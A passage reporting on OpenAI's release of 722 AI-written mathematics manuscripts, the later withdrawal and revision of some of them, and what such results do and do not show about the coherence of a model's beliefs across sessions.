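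On 6 October, weeks before the claimed disproof about 3-SAT, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. An average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

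Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error in one invalidated its argument and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

Independent checking had covered only part of the release by mid-October. Some manuscripts had no formal proof in Lean, and mathematicians still had to check the formal statements in the others. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. A few errors among 722 papers do not cast much doubt on the rest, particularly those with formal proofs, but they are a good reason not to count every manuscript as a theorem.

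Even if nearly all the results are correct, they are weak evidence that a model's beliefs are coherent. A mathematician can discard failed approaches and publish the one proof that works, but coherence has to hold between answers a model gives in different sessions, to people who word their questions differently, and a bettor can exploit a single contradiction. OpenAI had not released the model, so outside researchers could not give it the tests that Andrews and Sarkar gave other models.

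Better deduction should still help with some kinds of incoherence. A model that can prove a theorem has a reason to give it a probability of 100%, and a model that can work out how several questions are related can make its answers agree, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it was given all 14 together. But the model has to do this reasoning each time. If it spends three hours finding a proof, a new session without access to the proof may have to start again, whereas a logically omniscient agent would already have known the theorem.
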